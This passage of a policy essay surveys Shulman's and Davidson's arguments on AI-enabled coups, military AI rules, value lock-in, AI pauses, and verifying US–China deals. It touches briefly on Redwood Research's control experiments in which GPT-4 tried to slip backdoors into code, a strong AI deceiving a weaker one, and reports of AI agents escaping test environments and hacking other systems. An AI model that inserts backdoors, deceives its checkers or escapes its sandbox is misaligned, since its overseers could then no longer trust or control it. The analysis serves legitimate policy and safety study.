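Even a machine that always follows orders needs rules for whose orders to follow when the authorities disagree. Shulman gave the example of Latin American crises in which the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court was divided or backed one of them, and the army settled the dispute by choosing a side. If the army is automated, the people who wrote its rules have already made that choice, perhaps years earlier and without foreseeing the dispute.

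Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to settle unclear cases, and find a danger in each:

- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The authors might have intentions that nobody else can see in the text, so this gives them too much power.
- The AI could follow the rulings of a committee or court. If it always did so, the committee could order a coup itself. A human army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature.
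- The AI could interpret the text for itself. Somebody might then find a loophole that human soldiers would have laughed at.

A variation on the committee is to have the AI predict what its members would say if they were sane and acting in good faith. That blocks an obvious power grab, but it leaves the AI to decide what good faith means. The final recommendation is a very large search for difficult cases, including absurd ones, to find principles that rarely fail catastrophically.

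This answer is practical but incomplete, because in a real constitutional crisis both sides may have respectable legal arguments, and testing more cases won't reveal which side is right. Designers could instead have the machines do nothing in a disputed case until courts and legislators agree, but that would also favour one side, usually the one that already holds the government buildings.

### Coups without a robot army

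Shulman worried mostly about what happens once machines replace most security forces, but Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger could come sooner. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Plotters may need to automate or hack only a small part of an army, as long as they can keep the rest from stepping in. Neither country was an established democracy, where coups have been rare, so these cases are better evidence of how small a successful force can be than of how likely a coup would be in Washington or London.

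They also give more attention to people with AI capabilities that nobody else has. A president or company executive with sole access to the best systems could hack military machines or secretly have robots build new weapons. Such a person could also use AI for political strategy and remove checks on their power one legal step at a time. A government with cheap AI workers could enforce laws selectively against its opponents without relying on civil servants who might refuse or leak. Shulman hoped AI advice would improve state capacity, but a government could also use that capacity for this kind of repression.

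Davidson and colleagues differ from Shulman mainly in emphasis. He relies heavily on machines that refuse bad orders. They want that too, but they put more weight on dividing control so that safety doesn't depend on any single refusal. Different officers would command small groups of weapons, or the use of large groups would need approval from several people. More than one company would supply the military's AI. They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

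They also propose a remote off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. The switch would help if the machines themselves attacked the government, but whoever held it could also turn off the machines defending the government.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would-be rulers would attempt a coup only if it were easy, so even removable obstacles would prevent some coups. They thank Shulman for comments on a draft, so the overlap between their views and his is not independent confirmation.

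### Rules and limits in 2026

For now, AI companies write most of the rules their models follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it revised in October. It said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it did not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users give instructions within those limits. Shulman wanted a supermajority across rival factions to approve the rules for AI that could overthrow a government. Today's chatbots cannot do that, but a company that gets used to deciding alone may be slow to share the decision later.

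OpenAI also disagrees with Shulman about reprogramming. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the company wants its models to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and to report signs that someone has compromised that oversight. This is reasonable because a model that resists changes it considers illegal might also resist engineers trying to fix a dangerous fault, especially one that affects its judgement about what is legal. But if a model always accepts correction, the public has to trust whoever controls the training.

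Companies can also restrict how governments use AI through their contracts. Davidson and colleagues liked this approach partly because a government can't change a contract on its own. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested that idea. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's terms ruled out using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. In March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

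The Pentagon couldn't rewrite the contract, but it could drop Anthropic as a supplier and warn other companies what might happen if they refused. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

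In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

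Shulman's argument gives some support to both sides of the dispute. He warned both that a contractor might keep control of military AI and that a president might turn it against the constitution. A supplier can restrain a government only if it keeps some say over its models, which is what the Pentagon objected to. An "any lawful use" clause would not permit a coup, and the dispute was not about one, but under such a clause the government would usually be the first to judge whether its own use was lawful.

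After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Even a binding agreement would do little to prevent coups. Armies restrain their leaders when many people have to cooperate and some can refuse, but the only human involved could be the person staging the coup.

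### Locking in beliefs

A ruler with loyal machines could hold power without public support, but Shulman also worried that AI could change what the public and rulers believe. Value lock-in means using AI to stop evidence and reflection from changing the beliefs of a person, party or state.

Some people might choose a biased AI. Shulman pointed out that few people want a service that openly promises to lie to them, and that even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, or "truth". But many people prefer news that supports their side, and they could find a respectable excuse for wanting an AI that does the same. A religious believer might reason that their faith is certainly true, that "so-called honest AI" weakens people's faith, and that an AI should therefore help them avoid doubt.

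Such an AI would have to reason normally about whether a program will run, but differently about anything that threatened the doctrine. Shulman thought one of its first steps would be to stop the user from thinking about how somebody had set it up. An AI companion that talked to the user all day could then shape their friendships and moods as well as the news they see. Later technology might act directly on the brain to fix a commitment in place.

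Cheap AI labour would also help people promote beliefs that few experts will defend. Young-earth creationists, for example, can find only a tiny number of scientists to speak for them, but with AI they could produce large amounts of polished, consistent material without recruiting any.

Wiblin doubted that many people would want to shut themselves off from contrary evidence. He thought most people he knew would find it creepy, and that many people don't care enough about politics or religion to bother. He was more worried about governments imposing it on everyone, and Shulman's most detailed examples were about authoritarian states.

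Suppose a ruling party scores its officials on loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. Officials who believe the party line score higher than those who only pretend to, so believers get promoted. Eventually they run the country, and the party's propaganda has deceived its own leaders. Shulman contrasted this with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet Union while thinking much of the system was terrible, and who would not use violence to hold it together. Good loyalty scoring might have stopped his career early.

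Shulman thought something similar could happen in Iran. If the ruling clerics saw that some AI systems weakened faith and others strengthened it, they would choose the latter, including for themselves. Officials would then compete to look the most devout, and the whole leadership could become more extreme. Lock-in could also make a coup permanent. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely.

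Asked what anyone could do about this, Shulman suggested studying how the process works and explaining it to authoritarian leaders, who may not want to delude themselves. AI companies could also refuse to provide powerful models to governments such as North Korea's for propaganda, but that would not work if equally capable models were free to download.

Shulman's best guess was still that AI would greatly improve public knowledge, but that depends on people being able to tell honest AI from dishonest AI.

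Researchers could test part of Shulman's worry about lock-in by giving some people an AI that supports their existing views and others an ordinary chatbot. After several months, they would show everyone strong evidence against those views and compare how much each group changed its mind. If the people with the supportive AI changed their minds much less, the worry would look more serious.

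## When should governments slow AI down, and could rivals trust a deal?

Audits, new laws and machines that refuse illegal orders all take time to develop, and Shulman expected AI to leave governments very little time. One way to gain time is a pause, an agreed or imposed halt to training more powerful AI models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

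Shulman didn't sign the letter. He told 80,000 Hours that he sided with a later statement, which said AI might cause human extinction and deserved the same attention as pandemics and nuclear weapons. Several heads of leading AI companies signed that statement but not the letter.

### Why Shulman opposed an early pause

Shulman asked what people would do with the extra time from a slowdown, and thought they would need it most at crunch time, the podcast's phrase for the period when AI is close to automating AI research and progress is fastest. By then, AI might be able to hack the servers it runs on, and developers might have two months for safety work that needs six months or two years. Adding six months would quadruple a two-month window but lengthen a ten-year run-up by only 5%.

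A pause also holds back more progress when progress is fast. If AI research runs at ten times today's speed, a six-month pause holds back five years of progress at today's pace:

0.5 years × 10 = 5 years.

The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and safety researchers would still have just six calendar months. They would get more done in that time if the pause stopped companies from training stronger models but let existing AI help with safety research. The terms of a pause may therefore matter about as much as when it starts.

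Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a similar idea called a "surgical pause". The leading country would stop just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the most advanced models to study, and wait for slightly less time than its lead. With a two-year lead over China, the West could pause for almost two years and still be first. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. The few alignment researchers Alexander had asked also said GPT-4 already gave them plenty to work on, which weakens the case for waiting for better models before pausing.

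Shulman also worried that if only the companies that feared extinction paused, those that cared least about the danger would gain influence. The same applies to countries. The letter asked for a halt to training but not to the building of chip factories and data centres, so countries behind the United States could keep catching up. The race would then be closer at the critical stage, and the leader would have less time for safety.

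Shulman's last objection was political. A moratorium infuriates people who want the benefits of AI soon, and he thought it would do less good than alignment research or government supervision of companies that might cut corners. He agreed with Wiblin that people worried about AI should ask for measures that improve safety a lot without greatly annoying everyone else. Some of the measures he preferred would also help against coups or bioterrorism, so people with different worries could support them. He also feared that an early pause might use up society's willingness to pause later.

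### The case for demanding one now

Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, wants a much bigger pause than the letter asked for. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she defines a pause as a global, indefinite halt to AI more advanced than today's. She says people in AI safety long avoided campaigning because they assumed the public wouldn't understand, but polls then showed enormous support.

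In online discussions of Shulman's argument, Elmore replied that nobody can time a political demand so precisely. She argued that after a frightening AI accident, people will call for a pause only if they already know the idea and can see how it would have helped. She also doesn't accept that campaigners are using up limited goodwill, because they win support by repeating their case. In her view the danger is already too great, and governments should stop AI development first and work out the details afterwards.

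Another participant argued against Shulman by quoting a 2022 point from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, that US presidents who get laws through Congress tend to gain influence because people see that they can get things done. If pause campaigns work the same way, an early success would make a later one easier.

The comparison with presidents may be too favourable. A pause has visible drawbacks, but if it works, the disaster it prevents never happens. Shulman described the same problem with vaccine spending. If nothing went wrong after a six-month pause, voters could easily think it had been pointless.

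Another commenter narrowed the disagreement by arguing that governments are very unlikely to pause AI without a large rise in public concern, which will probably come near crunch time anyway. If so, campaigning now would mostly prepare for the late pause that Shulman prefers. Campaigners could also ask for a law that takes effect only when AI crosses a stated threshold, but someone outside the companies would have to be able to tell when that happened.

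Shulman and Elmore disagree more sharply about whether one country should stop alone. Elmore thinks a US pause would slow everybody, because other countries copy American research. Shulman granted this was partly true but still expected the gap to narrow. He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, where he favours negotiated reductions but wouldn't want NATO to destroy its whole arsenal while Russia and China kept theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, has moved towards Elmore's view. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since slowing American research would slow Chinese research too.

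An indefinite pause could also be hard to end. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that governments had turned some temporary moratoria into permanent ones, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Chips would keep improving during a long pause, so if the pause collapsed, companies could suddenly train much more powerful models instead of improving them gradually.

### Shulman's order of preference

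Shulman objected to a voluntary or one-sided pause, but said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. His preferred outcome was an international deal to limit the pace of progress while AI was taking over AI research.

Without a deal, Shulman preferred a race between large international blocs with one of them well ahead. The leader could then spend six months or a year on safety instead of two months and still finish first. He thought the worst case might be a very close race between companies, which he called "a corporate free-for-all".

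The middle option could make a coup easier. A long lead allows more time for safety, but it also gives one government or company sole access to the best AI, which Davidson and colleagues consider one of the main ways somebody could seize power. Shulman expected the leader to use some of the extra time to guard against a coup, but that works only if the people in charge aren't planning one themselves.

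### How a weaker country could check a stronger one

Countries that don't trust each other would need a way to judge each other's claims about AI. Shulman thought this would be fairly easy once the science was mature, because each country could train its own advisor from textbook knowledge.

A deal is much harder to trust early on, when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader offers a deal on safety standards and a share of the profits. The country behind can't judge the leader's AI well with its own weaker systems. The leader doesn't want to hand over its model for inspection, because the model is the source of its bargaining power. Even if it handed the model over, the inspectors might miss a backdoor.

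Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and Shulman's partial solution relies on this. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 works. The leader's AI might propose a way to prove that a data centre isn't training a new model. The other country's AI couldn't have invented the method, but it could check the proof by demanding evidence for each step and looking for contradictions.

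Both countries would agree on rules that make lying difficult, similar to the rules of reasoning Shulman proposed for philosophy. They could also require each side to film its experiments. Under good rules, a strong AI could convince a weaker one of something true but could not deceive it.

Shulman pointed to early work on this by Redwood Research. Its researchers had GPT-4 try to slip backdoors into computer programs, then tested ways of getting working code without letting any backdoors through. He said they had made some progress but hadn't fully succeeded.

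Software is also easier to check than much of what diplomats have to judge. No one can prove that a government will keep its word after a change of leader, and a stronger AI could mislead a weaker one by choosing which true facts to present. Shulman claimed only that the method might close the gap on some critical questions.

### AI 2040, a worked-out deal

Countries can avoid some of these problems by monitoring computer chips instead of judging each other's AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People would keep access to today's safe applications.

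The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a deal, called Plan A, year by year. The group offers it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario in July, they said superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

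Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the checks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Both governments would restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors.
- Most existing chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the others. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of them.
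- The countries would move these chips to data centres that the other side could audit, using monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

A cheating country might keep the other 1.5%. The group calculates that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so few chips.

From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and keep the resulting systems in guarded data centres to work on alignment. Alexander doubts the deal could last much longer than a decade or two. The New START treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and methods would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small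 enough to hide.

Plan A is close to the deal Shulman wanted, and it starts late, a year before superintelligence would have arrived. But it deliberately lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so if the agreement failed, the result could be the kind of close race he most wanted to avoid. Plan A addresses this by letting each side destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal, so that neither could race faster than before.

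Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verifying a deal doesn't settle who gains from it. China would like Plan A because it gives Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, but those terms are also the most likely to make the United States refuse. China would see a deal that kept the United States far ahead as containment.

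According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI forecasters that Alexander consulted in July 2026 put the chance of a verified US–China treaty at 1% (FutureSearch's system) and 2.2% (Preseen's). He didn't report a deadline, which matters because a treaty by 2040 is much more likely than one by 2027. The question excluded deals that relied only on human inspectors.

Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. The group has reason to be hopeful about its own plan, but Alexander notes that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past. Even if the chance were only 2%, governments would lose little by negotiating, since they could refuse to sign unless enough other countries joined. Shulman's warning applies to countries that slow down first and hope for a treaty later.

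### Has stronger evidence made governments act?

Shulman expected political support for a pause to grow once AI had clearly reached "spectacular capabilities". AI has started to speed up its own development, so if he was right, governments should be doing more in 2026 than they were in 2023.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be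 surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

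On the central estimate, a six-month pause today would hold back as much progress as a year brought at the older pace, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 8 to 18 months. That is far less than the five years in the tenfold example, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. Shulman's moment for a pause could therefore come soon.

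Some people in the industry have become more willing to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that rogue AI agents working in large groups might be only six months away from seizing control of the internet. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that he wanted the slowdown to be global. METR's staff were inside Anthropic at the time, measuring how much faster its models were improving. Amodei called for a general slowdown while his own researchers were speeding up, as Shulman would expect of a worried company without a binding deal.

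Shulman praised the US executive order of October 2023 because it made companies report on the training of powerful new models, so officials could step in as dangers appeared. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, even though AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

The same administration has since taken more control. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June order setting up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order doesn't create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

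These powers show that Washington can act quickly, but they mainly affect the release of models. At crunch time, much of the danger would come from AI that a company was using internally to build its successor. The 2023 order at least required reports on training. METR had inside access to Anthropic only because the company granted it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why outside checks matter. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

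The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Lawmakers passed the underlying AI Act in 2024, before the recent evidence, but the Commission's use of these powers might show that the evidence changed minds. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

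In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US had announced regular discussions with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. This is more than the two governments were doing when Shulman spoke, but neither has accepted a limit on the pace of AI research.

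In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the closest thing to an AI pause in American politics. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. Shulman thinks slowing down does the most good at that stage, but he would still worry about China catching up if the United States passed the ban alone.
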